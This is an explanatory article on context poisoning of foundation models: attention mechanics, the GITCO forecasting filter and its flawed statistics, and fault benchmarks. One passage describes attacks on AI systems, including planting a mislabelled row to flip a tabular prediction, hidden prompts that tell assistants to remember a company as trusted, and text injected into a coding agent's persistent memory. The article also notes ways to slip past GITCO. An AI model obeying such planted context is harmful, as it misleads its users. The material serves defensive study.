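# Context poisoning in foundation models: how a few inputs steer the output, and filters that act at inference time

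## What context poisoning is and how attention makes it possible

Context poisoning occurs when a small part of an AI model's input harms its output, while the model itself stays unchanged. It affects foundation models, which are neural networks that a developer trains once on broad data and other people then apply to new tasks, often without further training. The best-known ones generate text, while others forecast time series such as electricity demand, predict missing labels in a table, or interpret images. Most users keep the model frozen, meaning they don't change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The input must therefore supply any information the model needs about the specific task, so a bad section of input can spoil the output of an otherwise sound model.

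### What the model reads

The context is everything a model reads when it makes one prediction. For a language model, this is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it often includes whole passages that a search tool has fetched. A tabular foundation model reads a table of rows with known labels, plus one query row whose label it has to predict. A forecasting model reads the past of a series in patches, which are short blocks of consecutive time steps. *GITCO* (Pandey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave the forecaster TimesFM 2.5 a history of 512 time steps, or 16 patches of 32 steps each. In image models, patches are small squares of the picture. A segment is a single token, passage, row or patch.

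Training-data poisoning is a better-known problem with a similar name, in which an attacker slips corrupted examples into a model's training data. Training builds their effect into the weights, so every copy of the model has the fault, and deleting the examples afterward doesn't remove it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of bad documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow. Researchers disagree about whether more training on clean data can fix a poisoned model. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) reports that it is not enough, while the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* suggest that it may eventually work in some settings.

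Context poisoning acts later and does not change the weights. The bad segment takes effect during the forward pass, the run of the input through the network's layers that produces a prediction (a language model repeats this for each token it writes). Deleting the segment and running the model again removes the effect. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) explains that when a model takes its context straight from a database in daily use, a new row affects the next prediction, with no training run in between during which someone might have checked the row.

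An attacker who can write a row into the database can often delete it after the prediction. Unless the operator has logged the context, nobody can then work out why the model answered as it did. Deleting the row also doesn't reverse a loan that the bank has already granted. The boundary between context and training data is not entirely sharp. Alparslan points out that labelled rows in a context resemble training data because the model draws its inferences from them, and resemble ordinary input because they arrive at prediction time and change no weights. If the operator assembles the context once and reuses it for months, a bad row stays in it that whole time.

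### How attention weighs the segments

Most foundation models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information between segments by a calculation called attention. For each segment, a layer computes two lists of numbers: a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. For the position that is collecting information, say the forecast or the next word, the layer computes a third list, the query. Write q for the query, kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of segment i, d for the length of a key, and n for the number of segments. The calculation then has three lines:

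score: sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

weight: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output: a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The first line measures how well a key matches the query, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing just because the lists are long. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The third line averages the values, weighting each segment's value by its attention weight.

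The exponential in the middle line allows one segment to dominate the others. If a segment's score is 1 higher than another's, its weight is about 2.7 times as large. A lead of 3 makes it about 20 times as large, and a lead of 5 about 148 times. Suppose a forecaster has 16 patches, 15 of which have the same score. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each value is a single number, 10 for the 15 ordinary patches and 50 for the remaining one, which contains a spike.

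| Lead in score of the odd patch | Its attention weight | Weight of each other patch | Averaged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 57% | 2.9% | 32.9 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.6% | 46.3 |

If all 16 patches have equal scores, the patch with the spike distorts the average somewhat, as any outlier would. If its score is 5 higher than the others, the other 15 patches contribute very little, and the result is close to the spike. This happens because the weights must add up to 1, so any weight the spiked patch gains is taken from the clean ones.

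This toy example is much simpler than a real transformer, which has many layers, each running several attention calculations side by side. These calculations are called heads, and each has its own queries, keys and values. A patch can dominate one head and have little effect on another. The arithmetic shows that a single segment can dominate an average, but not that this happened in any particular bad forecast. A few models are close to the toy example. In the tabular model TabPFN, as Alparslan describes it, the last step is an attention calculation over the context rows in which the values are simply the rows' labels. Each attention weight is therefore how much that row's label counts toward the prediction, and anyone with access to the model's internals can read the weights.

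### Three uses of the term

Researchers in different fields have attached the phrase "context poisoning" to rather different troubles, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

In forecasting, context poisoning can be accidental. Pandey and colleagues use the term for a stretch of history that contains a burst of volatility, a sudden shift in level or a spurious seasonal pattern, and that degrades the forecast even when the rest of the history is clean. A broken sensor or a one-off strike could cause one.

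Security researchers use "context poisoning" to mean a deliberate attack. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers attempts to persistently change the behaviour of an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering) by manipulating its context. The planted segment can be very simple. Alparslan copied the row whose label a tabular model was about to predict, gave the copy the wrong label, and put it among the context rows, where it often flipped the prediction. An attacker can pick the segment that will match the query best, whereas accidental contamination would match it that well only by chance.

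A third group of researchers studies long prompts, where the harm comes from the accumulation of irrelevant text. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) defines context poisoning by a curve that shows how far accuracy falls as irrelevant text lengthens a short prompt containing the evidence for an answer. The added segments, called distractors, leave the right answer unchanged but compete with the evidence. No single distractor has to be odd or malicious. In the example above, a lead of 5 gave one segment 91% of the weight among 16 segments. If that segment is the evidence and there are 1,000 segments, the same lead gives it only 13%. Adding distractors also raises the chance that one of them outscores the evidence, which is the basis of a theorem that Ghaffari and colleagues prove.

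The phrase is also used for false statements that lodge in an agent's own notes, a use that cuts across these three. It appears in Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025), which describes the model playing the video game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the program that ran the game. It kept a list of goals in the context, replaced the record of past actions with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. The model regularly had false beliefs about the game. At several points it spent many hours searching for a cup of tea, an item that exists only in later remakes. The worst cases arose when misinformation had spread through the goals and summaries, so that deleting one segment would leave the same falsehood in others. According to *Gemini 2.5*, these cases could take a very long time to undo.

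Attackers also try to plant instructions in these notes. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, in web links from 60 days of email traffic. The prompts were placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as, for instance, a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. A user who knows about such an entry can easily delete it from the assistant's saved memories. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an article from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes how researchers at Cisco used a malicious software project to write to the persistent memory of the coding agent Claude Code. The planted text influenced later sessions in unrelated projects and survived reboots. Anthropic, which makes the agent, closed that route by no longer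 placing user memories in the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model treats as most authoritative.

### Attention weight and influence

A segment with a large attention weight is often the one steering the output, but not always, because weight and effect are different quantities. In the 16-patch example, if the odd patch had the value 10 like its neighbours, it could take 91% of the weight and the average would still be exactly 10. Something similar happens in language models with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention but carry little information. A segment can also affect the output while receiving almost no weight in a later layer, if it altered its neighbours in an early layer and the later layer picks up its effect from them.

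What matters for poisoning is influence, meaning how much the output changes when someone removes or alters the segment. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, set out the standard test, which they call leave-one-out. Choose a number that describes the output. For a language model this could be the log-probability of the answer it originally gave, and for a tabular model the probability of a label. Compute the number with the full context, remove one segment, compute it again, and compare:

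influence of segment i = φ(full context) − φ(context without segment i)

Here φ is the chosen number. The test needs one extra run of the model per segment, which is feasible for 16 patches but not for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Liaw and colleagues propose a way to estimate all the values at once. It relies on an assumption about how smoothly the output changes when a segment is partly suppressed. If the assumption holds, the number of runs depends on the acceptable error, not on the length of the prompt. They tested the method on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B.

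The forward pass already computes attention weights, which makes them a convenient way to estimate how much each input influences the output. Doubts about how well they predict influence date back to 2019 and to text models much smaller than today's. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared the weights with how much the output changed when words were left out. The two matched poorly, and they argued that the weights therefore do not explain a model's decisions. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith found that the word with the highest weight usually mattered more than one with a lower weight, but in many cases even the top word had little effect on the decision.

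*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tests whether attention weights show which tokens influence the output of current language models. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini reads an American football report and states the length of the shortest field goal. One head puts high weight on the three field-goal distances in the text, while two others favour unrelated words. When the weights are averaged over all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scores highest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore removed random sets of tokens from 2,000 training examples, measured the effect on the output, and gave each head a coefficient based on how well its weights predicted that effect. With these coefficients, attention identified influential tokens about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence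 if they are first calibrated against removals. The raw average, which people usually plot, is a poor guide for some models.

Pandey and colleagues write that anomalous patches capture disproportionate attention and thereby corrupt the forecast. Their main results compare forecast errors with and without a smoothed patch. These results are evidence that the patches influence the forecast, but it remains a plausible inference that they do so by capturing attention.

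Measuring a passage's influence by removing it can also mislead. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a passage that correctly states that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model already knows this from training, removing the passage changes nothing, so its score is near zero even though it supports the answer. If an attacker plants a false passage twice, each copy will probably look harmless too, because the other still steers the output when one is removed. A high score doesn't prove harm either, since the only passage that contains the right answer should also score high.

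### How a filter works

An inference-time filter tries to find and neutralise bad segments while the frozen model is in use. It has to detect, decide and act, though the order varies.

Detection scores how suspicious each segment of the context is, and can use attention weights, influence, or the content alone. Alparslan found all the copied rows planted in his experiment without access to the model, by searching the context for rows identical to the query row in every feature. What counts as suspicious depends on the kind of poisoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved a model's answers to questions over several passages by keeping the most influential passages and dropping the rest. This is a sensible way to remove distractors, but it would be a bad defense against a forged passage, which is likely to be among the most influential and so would be kept.

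A part called the gate determines whether to intervene or which segments to let through. Its typical mistake is the false positive, an intervention on a clean context. Even the duplicate check flagged about 2% of rows in tables that nobody had attacked, because real tables contain duplicates. GITCO, the filter that Pandey and colleagues built for forecasting models, first uses general features of the history to determine whether to intervene, and only then looks for the worst patch.

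The last step can be removal, smoothing, down-weighting or isolation. Removal is the most thorough, but it is risky when the gate is wrong. Ghaffari and colleagues show that reducing the number of distractors helps only if the evidence is seldom removed with them. Smoothing suits time series, where removing a patch would leave a gap, so GITCO replaces the points in the suspect patch with short moving averages. Down-weighting keeps the segment but lowers its score before the softmax. Subtracting 5 from the score of the odd patch in the last row of the table reduces its share of the weight from 91% back to 6.25%. With isolation, the model answers from each passage separately and a further step combines the answers, so a forged passage can corrupt the answer based on it but can't directly affect the others.

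## A forecasting model and one odd stretch of history: the GITCO filter

GITCO (Gated Inference-Time Context Optimization) is a filter that smooths at most one of the 16 patches in a forecasting model's history, so any change in forecast error must come from that edit. Pandey and colleagues at Birla AI Labs in Mumbai and two Indian universities published it as a workshop paper in June 2026.

### How the forecaster reads its history

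The main test model, TimesFM 2.5, is the September 2025 version of a Google forecaster. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which is based on the design of language models but uses patches of numbers in place of words. A history of 512 hourly steps covers about three weeks and splits into 16 patches of 32 steps, each covering a day and eight hours. A small network converts each patch into a single vector, and layers of attention then mix the 16 vectors. Each position can draw on its own patch and earlier ones but not later ones, so the forecast comes from the last position, the only one that can draw on the whole history.

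The model predicts 128 steps at once. For a longer forecast, it appends its own predictions to the history and runs again, so an odd patch that distorts the first 128 steps can distort the later ones too.

Hugging Face's documentation for TimesFM 2.5, a public version of the model, gives a maximum history of 16,384 steps, or 512 patches. Pandey and colleagues used only 16 patches. A single odd patch makes up 6% of that history but only 0.2% of the longest one, so their results may not carry over to users who supply more data.

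They measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it because older measures, such as percentage errors, can become infinite or undefined when a series contains zeros. MASE divides the average error of the forecast by the average error that a naive rule makes on the history. In the seasonal version the naive rule repeats the value from one season earlier, for example the same hour yesterday. Write yₜ for the true value at step t, ŷₜ for the forecast, H for the number of forecast steps, T for the length of the history and m for the length of a season:

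MASE = (average of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the H forecast steps) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over steps m + 1 to T of the history)

Suppose electricity demand typically differs by 20 megawatts from its level at the same hour the day before. A forecast that is off by 15 megawatts on average has a MASE of 0.75. If a filter cuts the error to 14.7 megawatts, MASE falls to 0.735. That is a drop of 0.015 in absolute terms and 2% in relative terms, a distinction that matters for GITCO's headline result.

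### From the Gate to the smoothed patch

GITCO has three parts: the Gate, the Router and the Critic. The Gate is a yes-or-no classifier that uses only summary features of the history. If it returns no, the model forecasts from the original history. Pandey and colleagues trained the Gate to avoid disturbing clean histories, even if it misses some bad ones.

In their account, the two features that matter most are seasonal strength and spectral entropy. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark used in the test, explains both. Seasonal strength measures how far a series repeats at regular intervals. Spectral entropy is low when the signal stands out from the noise and high when the series is hard to forecast. The Gate learned to intervene on histories that lack clear seasonality or have high entropy, and to leave alone the more structured ones in between.

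The paper describes this rule inconsistently. When discussing a second model, Pandey and colleagues write that three features together account for the full TimesFM gate: lumpiness (how much the variance changes from one part of a series to another), spectral entropy, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The list omits seasonal strength, supposedly the main feature.

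When the Gate returns yes, the Router uses other features to choose one of three versions of the Critic. A fairly stable series goes to UniProbe, or to StatProbe if it has many outliers. A volatile series mostly goes to ShapeProbe, a convolutional network, which is suited to detecting local shapes. This route covers series that wander persistently, whose Hurst exponent (a measure of long-term memory) is close to 1. Pandey and colleagues say little about how the other two probes work.

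The chosen Critic gives each of the 16 patches a disruption probability between 0 and 1, and GITCO smooths the patch with the highest one. Because only the ranking matters, GITCO changes a patch whenever the Gate returns yes, even if all 16 probabilities are low. If an anomaly straddles two patches, GITCO smooths at most one of them.

The smoothing is a 5-point moving average, which replaces each value in the patch with the mean of five consecutive values. If every value in a patch is 10 except for a single 50, the spike becomes a low bump of five 18s, because the average of four 10s and a 50 is 18. This is a sensible repair for a brief glitch, but it does much less for the other two anomalies that Pandey and colleagues name as causes of context poisoning, a shift in level and a spurious seasonal pattern. If the series jumps to 50 and stays there for the whole patch, the averages are also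 50, except perhaps at the edges. A false cycle that repeats every 24 steps keeps about 93% of its height. Pandey and colleagues describe the moving average as a heuristic against high-frequency anomalies. They add that finding the right patch mattered more in preliminary tests than the choice of smoothing method, but they give no numbers.

The same averaging can also do harm. If demand peaks for one hour every morning, the moving average flattens that peak just as it flattens a glitch, and the model loses part of the pattern it was supposed to continue.

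### Results on TimesFM 2.5

The test used 53 datasets from GIFT-Eval, on subjects including road traffic, taxi trips, weather and births. For each dataset, Pandey and colleagues moved the 512-step window forward one step at a time, for at most 300 windows, and averaged the MASE. For 11-fold cross-validation, they split the datasets into 11 groups of about five, trained on ten groups and tested on the other, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

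Cross-validation depends on keeping the groups separate, and some of these 53 datasets come from the same source. Aksu and colleagues describe 23 datasets in the test portion of GIFT-Eval. The count rises to 53 because some sources appear at several sampling rates, such as Seattle traffic every five minutes and every hour. If the hourly version is in the training groups and the five-minute version is in the test group, the test is easier than it looks. Pandey and colleagues don't report whether they kept versions of the same source in the same group.

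GITCO intervened on 24 of the 53 datasets. Its precision, the share of interventions that lowered the error, was 78.0%. Its recall, the share of improvable datasets on which it intervened, was 57.6%. Of the interventions that failed to help, 83.3% made the forecast worse. Pandey and colleagues calculated the gain a perfect chooser with hindsight could have achieved using the same three probes and moving average. GITCO achieved 89.9% of that gain, because forecasts on the improvable datasets it missed could have improved only a little.

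These percentages come from small counts. The recall of 57.6% matches 19 out of 33, and no other fraction with a denominator up to 53 rounds to it. The precision of 78.0% can't be a simple share of the 24 interventions, because 19 successes would give 79.2% and 18 would give 75%. It may be an average over the 11 groups. Either way, there were only five or six false positives, too few to show much about how false positives behave.

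Pandey and colleagues ran the system with parts removed to find out what each part contributes. The versions without a Router use one fixed probe. In the table, the summed gain is the total of the percentage reductions in MASE across the datasets, and the last column divides that total by 53.

| Version | Datasets changed | Share of these that improved | Summed gain (percentage points) | Mean gain over all 53 |
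|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always intervene | 53 | 35.85% | 4.41 | 0.08% |
| Gate only | 24 | 45.83% | 24.83 | 0.47% |
| Router only | 53 | 37.74% | 42.16 | 0.80% |
| Gate and Router | 24 | 78.0% | 57.33 | 1.08% |

Smoothing a patch in every dataset helped 19 datasets and failed to help 34, and the gains barely outweighed the losses. This is good evidence that some selection is necessary.

It is less clear that the Gate produces most of the gain, though Pandey and colleagues call it the dominant source of value and build a principle on that claim. In their table, adding the Gate to the Router raises the summed gain by 15 points, while adding the Router to the Gate raises it by 32. The 78.0% precision they list for the Gate also depends on the Router, because the same Gate with a fixed probe scored only 45.83% (11 successes in 24).

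The Router's large contribution is puzzling. In cross-validation it picked the best of the three probes 33.3% of the time, with a spread of 28.4 points, which is no better than random guessing would average. Pandey and colleagues explain that the second-best probe is often nearly as good, so a wrong pick does little harm. But if all three probes were nearly interchangeable, a fixed probe should have done almost as well as the Router, and it achieved less than half the gain. The explanation and the fixed probe's result could both be right if the fixed probe happened to be a poor one and the other two were similar. A version that picked a probe at random would have tested this, but the table doesn't include one.

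### The headline figure

Pandey and colleagues give the main result in their abstract as an average MASE reduction of 1.95%. In the body of the paper they add a figure of 4.30% for the 24 datasets on which GITCO intervened. They also report two totals, an absolute reduction of 1.032 MASE and a summed percentage reduction of 57.33 points. Dividing each total by the number of datasets gives:

1.032 / 53 = 0.0195 and 1.032 / 24 = 0.0430

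57.33 / 53 = 1.08 and 57.33 / 24 = 2.39

The printed percentages match the first line exactly, except that someone seems to have converted 0.0195 MASE to 1.95%, which would be right only if the average MASE before filtering were 1. The paper defines a percentage gain by comparing each dataset with its own unfiltered error. By that definition, the average reduction is 1.08% over all datasets and 2.39% over the 24. Pandey and colleagues incorrectly write that the 57.33 points correspond to the 1.95%.

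The two totals can both be correct. Their ratio is 1.032 / 0.5733 = 1.8, so the gains came mostly from datasets where the model's MASE was well above 1. An absolute sum gives such datasets extra weight. Cutting MASE from 4 to 3.96 counts eight times as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.495, although both are improvements of 1%. The usual GIFT-Eval score avoids this problem by dividing each error by that of the seasonal naive forecast and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a later benchmark, uses the same method.

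A gain of 1.08% is small, but leading forecasting models can differ by about this much. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compared the leading models on GIFT-Eval. The paper's own model came first, with a MASE 30.2% below the seasonal naive forecast, while TimesFM 2.5 was 29.5% below. That gap is about 1% of TimesFM's error. The comparison with GITCO is rough because the two averages cover different sets of tasks and use different formulas.

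If 57.33 points are 89.9% of the gain possible with hindsight, the maximum is about 63.8 points, or 1.2% per dataset. Even a perfect chooser, limited to these probes and this moving average, would hardly have changed the average forecast. Perhaps odd patches do little damage to TimesFM on these datasets, or perhaps smoothing one patch repairs only a small part of the damage. This experiment can't show which, because nobody knows which patches were really faulty.

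The paper also gives no margin of error for the gain. The evaluation uses up to 300 windows per dataset, but neighboring windows share 511 of their 512 steps, so they provide far fewer than 300 independent tests.

### When avoiding false positives matters most

Pandey and colleagues set out a formula for what a gate is worth. In slightly simpler notation, let N₊ be the number of improvable datasets and N₋ the number of others. Let g be the average gain from intervening on an improvable one and l the average loss from intervening on one of the others. R is the recall, and F is the false positive rate, the share of the other datasets on which the gate wrongly intervenes. Then:

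expected value = N₊ · R · g − N₋ · F · l

From this the paper derives its Gating Primacy Principle: whenever l is larger than g, lowering the false positive rate is worth strictly more than raising the recall. The formula is sound, but the principle doesn't follow from it, because the principle ignores N₊ and N₋.

Consider, as a counterexample, 33 improvable datasets and 20 others, with invented values of 1 unit for a gain and 1.5 units for a loss, so that the loss is larger, as the principle requires. Raising recall by ten percentage points adds 33 × 0.1 × 1 = 3.3 units. Lowering the false positive rate by ten percentage points saves 20 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.0 units. Raising recall helps more here because there are more improvable datasets than others.

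The room left to improve recall and the false positive rate also matters. Suppose the gate intervenes correctly on 19 of the 33 datasets and wrongly on 5 of the 20. If each correct intervention gains 1 unit and each wrong one loses 1.5, the gate's value is 19 − 7.5 = 11.5 units. Eliminating all five mistakes would raise that to 19, while catching the 14 missed datasets would raise it to 25.5. Lowering the false positive rate by one percentage point is worth more than raising recall by one point only if N₋ · l is larger than N₊ · g, which here requires a loss of more than 1.65 times the gain. With the two group sizes swapped, the loss would only have to exceed about 0.61 times the gain.

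A weaker version of the principle still holds. If a single series is improvable with probability p, intervening helps on average when p · g is larger than (1 − p) · l, where g is the gain if the series is improvable and l is the loss if it isn't. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.5, p must exceed 60%, and the gate should require a higher p if the loss is larger.

In this experiment, the average mistake probably did not do more harm than the average success did good. Pandey and colleagues write that it did, but they print neither average. They found that 83.3% of false positives did harm, which measures how often harm occurred but not how large it was. The "always intervene" row is evidence against their claim. In that row, 19 datasets improved and 34 did not, yet the sum was still slightly positive, so the average gain among the 19 must have been at least 1.8 times the average loss among the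 34. This ratio is not a direct estimate of g and l, since some of the 34 would have improved with a different probe. But it does suggest that smoothing is dangerous more because of the number of datasets it harms than because of the size of each loss.

### No usable gate for Chronos-2

Pandey and colleagues repeated the procedure on Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, with the same 53 datasets and the same features. They found no usable gate, so they had no filter to deploy. Every rule they tried had low precision and low recall, and the cut-off values changed from one group of datasets to the next.

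Pandey and colleagues stress that Chronos-2 isn't immune. With hindsight, smoothing one patch improved its forecasts on 12 to 24 of the 53 datasets, but the features didn't predict which ones. They therefore propose that each model has a context sensitivity profile, which relates the features of a series to the improvement expected from editing its history. They think the profile of TimesFM 2.5 is compact enough to learn from 53 examples, while that of Chronos-2 either depends on features they didn't compute or has no sharp boundary.

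The two models process outliers differently. Ansari and colleagues explain that Chronos-2 first expresses each value as a number of standard deviations from the mean of the history, then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves much like a logarithm for large values. A spike of 10 standard deviations becomes 3.0 and an ordinary deviation of 1 becomes 0.88, so the spike enters the model about 3.4 times as large as the ordinary deviation, rather than 10 times. Chronos-2 also has a special token between the history and the forecast to serve as an attention sink. Either feature might change which series benefit from smoothing. Nobody has shown that they explain the missing gate, and testing this by switching them off would require retraining the model.

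Another possible explanation is noise. Choosing the best of three probes for each dataset in hindsight, and counting any positive result as an improvement, will make some datasets look improvable by luck, and no feature could predict which ones. If smoothing has only tiny effects on Chronos-2, these lucky cases could make up a large part of the 12 to 24, and the failure to learn a gate would then be little evidence about the model's architecture. Only two models have been tested, with one success and one failure, so the term "context sensitivity profile" labels the difference between them but does not yet explain it.

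### The measurements that are missing

Pandey and colleagues report no attention weights to support their claim about captured attention. They could have obtained these weights because, according to Hugging Face, the public software for TimesFM 2.5 can return them for all 16 heads in each of its 20 layers. A direct test would compare the weight on the patch that the Critic picked with the weight on its neighbors. It would then reduce attention to that patch without changing the patch's values, and check whether the forecast improves as much as it does after smoothing.

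Such a test matters because an odd patch can spoil a forecast in other ways. Forecasting models rescale their input so that a series in the millions and a series in the tens look alike. TimesFM 2.5 does this with running means and standard deviations, updated patch by patch. A large spike can therefore change the scaling of later patches, even if no head gives the spike much attention. Smoothing the spike would fix this too, so the forecast errors alone would not show which problem had been fixed.

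Another possibility is that many of the improved histories contained nothing anomalous. The results count one decision per dataset, and the Gate tends to pick series that lack seasonality or are noisy throughout, which are traits of a whole series rather than signs of a brief fault. Smoothing any part of a noisy series might help a little. The obvious control is to smooth a randomly chosen patch in the same 24 datasets. Another would be to insert faults at known places and see whether the Critic finds them. The paper includes neither test, and it compares GITCO only with the unfiltered model, not with ordinary outlier cleaning.

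Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the 89.9% depends on their three probes and one smoothing method. A better repair, such as replacing a shifted patch with values from the previous season, might raise the ceiling and so lower GITCO's share of it.

They also ran no test against an attacker, although in their impact statement they credit the Gate with preventing "catastrophic forecasting errors caused by context poisoning". Average error reductions of 1% or 2% are not evidence that it prevents catastrophic errors. An attacker who knew how GITCO works could tamper with the kind of regular series that the Gate leaves alone, or spread the change over several patches, since the filter smooths only one. The moving average would also leave a lasting shift in level almost intact.

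Google has since replaced the model GITCO was built for. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes the successor, released in August, which keeps the 32-step patches but can process several related series together, using attention within and between them. A fault in one series could therefore affect the forecast for another, and GITCO, which processes a single history, has no step to detect this. After the failure on Chronos-2, there is also no reason to assume the old Gate would suit the new model.

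## What faulty and manipulated histories do to forecasting models

GITCO improved forecasts by about 1% on average, but Pandey and colleagues used histories as they found them, so nobody knew which patches were faulty. Other researchers have damaged clean histories in known ways and compared the forecasts before and after. When the damage imitated accidental faults, a short local anomaly usually did little harm. False level shifts and stuck sensors did far more harm, and false level shifts also misled models without attention.

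### Four kinds of fault

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasting models on six datasets of electricity and weather readings. For each test they took a clean history of 336 steps, made a copy with one fault, and had the model forecast the next 96 steps from both. They scored both forecasts against the same true future. The faults came in four kinds and five levels of difficulty:

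- A local shock adds a brief event, such as a spike or a passing drift, to one stretch of the history and distorts its timing.
- A broken dependency gives several related series a shared event with the wrong timing, strength or direction, so that each series looks plausible alone.
- A regime change with missing data gives the series a new level, trend, seasonal pattern and noise level from some point on, and deletes blocks of readings around that point.
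- A cascading failure starts in one sensor and carries its error into the series that depend on it.

Zhao and colleagues put the faults where they expected them to matter. They scored each stretch of the history on whether the series changes its behavior there, how close the stretch is to a peak or trough of the cycle, how much it fluctuates, and how much a reference model's forecast changes when they hide it. They then picked one of the highest-scoring stretches. If a fault has only a weak effect, its position is therefore unlikely to be the reason, although a stretch that matters to the reference model may matter less to TimesFM.

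The table gives the median rise in squared error for two of the four faults. It then gives the mean absolute error, first on clean histories and then averaged over all four faults. Chronos is the predecessor of Chronos-2, and Moirai is a forecasting foundation model from Salesforce. PatchTST is a transformer, and DLinear is a simple linear model. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes one step at a time and keeps a running summary.

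| Model | Attention | Local shock | Regime change with missing data | Absolute error, clean | Absolute error, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | yes | 8% | 87,000% | 0.44 | 4.89 |
| Chronos | yes | 3% | 69,000% | 0.50 | 5.07 |
| Moirai | yes | 2% | 46,000% | 0.54 | 4.95 |
| PatchTST | yes | 13% | 37,000% | 0.50 | 3.76 |
| Last value repeated | no | 0% | 27,000% | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| DLinear | no | 7% | 25,000% | 0.51 | 3.34 |
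| LSTM | no | 0% | 9% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The local shock is the closest match to the accidental context poisoning that Pandey and colleagues describe, and it had little effect. If a shock raises TimesFM's error by 8%, a filter that undid it perfectly would cut the error on the faulty history by only about 7%. The shock also affected the three foundation models less than NLinear, another linear model without attention, whose median error rose by 15%. Medians can hide rare, very large errors, but Zhao and colleagues counted the cases in which a fault multiplied a model's error by ten or more. All 884 were under the regime change or the cascading failure.

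### Why the last-value forecast fails too

A rise of 87,000% multiplies the error by about 870. The simplest forecast, which repeats the last reading, also had a median rise of 27,000%, even though it has no attention mechanism for an anomaly to capture. The rise may therefore not reflect a special weakness of foundation models, although Zhao and colleagues largely interpret it that way.

The last-value forecast fails because Zhao and colleagues change only the history. Under the regime change, the readings drift to a new level while the true future stays at the old one, so repeating the last reading misses by roughly the size of the drift, which was very large. The forecast's mean squared error was 129.5 over all four faults. Two of the faults hardly affected it, so the other two must average about 258, which has a square root of about 16. If the data have the usual scaling for these datasets,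 as clean errors near 1 suggest, the typical miss was about 16 standard deviations.

The percentages also exaggerate the differences between models, because they are calculated relative to each model's clean error. On the Electricity dataset, faults multiplied TimesFM's squared error by 2,090 and the last-value forecast's by only 85, because TimesFM's clean forecasts were about 20 times as accurate. With faults, TimesFM's squared error was 214 and the last-value forecast's was 171, a gap of 25%. The foundation models are also worst in absolute terms, as Zhao and colleagues point out in reply, but TimesFM's mean absolute error was only 2% higher than the last-value forecast's.

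TimesFM may have done slightly worse than the last-value forecast because it extended the false trend, while the last-value forecast stays flat. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that strong priors from pretraining, such as smoothness and regular periods, amplify the error. They tested neither explanation. They also report results only for the change of regime and the missing readings combined, so it isn't clear how much of the harm comes from lost information and how much from the false level.

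The LSTM's resistance probably comes from the limits on its running summary. Every number in the summary lies between −1 and 1, however extreme the input, so the forecasts can't move far outside the range learned in training. Zhao and colleagues give a related explanation, that the running summary dilutes the fault. The limits help only when the shift is false. Zhao and colleagues describe the regime change as a real event, such as a power grid entering emergency operation, but after a real event the future would follow the new regime too. A model that relied on recent history would then be right and the LSTM might be badly wrong, but the test doesn't include that case.

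A forecasting method that relies on recent readings will go wrong when those readings are 16 standard deviations off, whether it uses attention, a linear formula or a copy of the last number, so attention isn't necessary for this failure. Attention might still add to the harm inside a transformer, but comparing final errors can't show whether it does.

### Stuck sensors and single spikes

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) simulates only measurement faults, for which it makes sense to leave the future unchanged. It excludes changes in the process itself. SensorFault-Bench, the paper's benchmark, gives each model 96 hours of readings and applies eight faults at random severity. One of the models tested was Chronos-2, for which Pandey and colleagues had found no usable gate.

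Two of the four datasets, ETTh1 and Traffic, required forecasts for every sensor. ETTh1 has seven readings from an electricity transformer, and Traffic has 862 road sensors. On both, stuck sensors, which repeat one reading for part or all of the history, raised Chronos-2's error the most. Its squared error rose by 45% on ETTh1 and 91% on Traffic, the largest worst-case rises among the seven models. Spikes, drift, noise and a weakened signal form another group of faults, which alter the recorded values. The worst fault in this group raised the error by 15% on ETTh1 and 12% on Traffic, so spikes raised it by at most that much.

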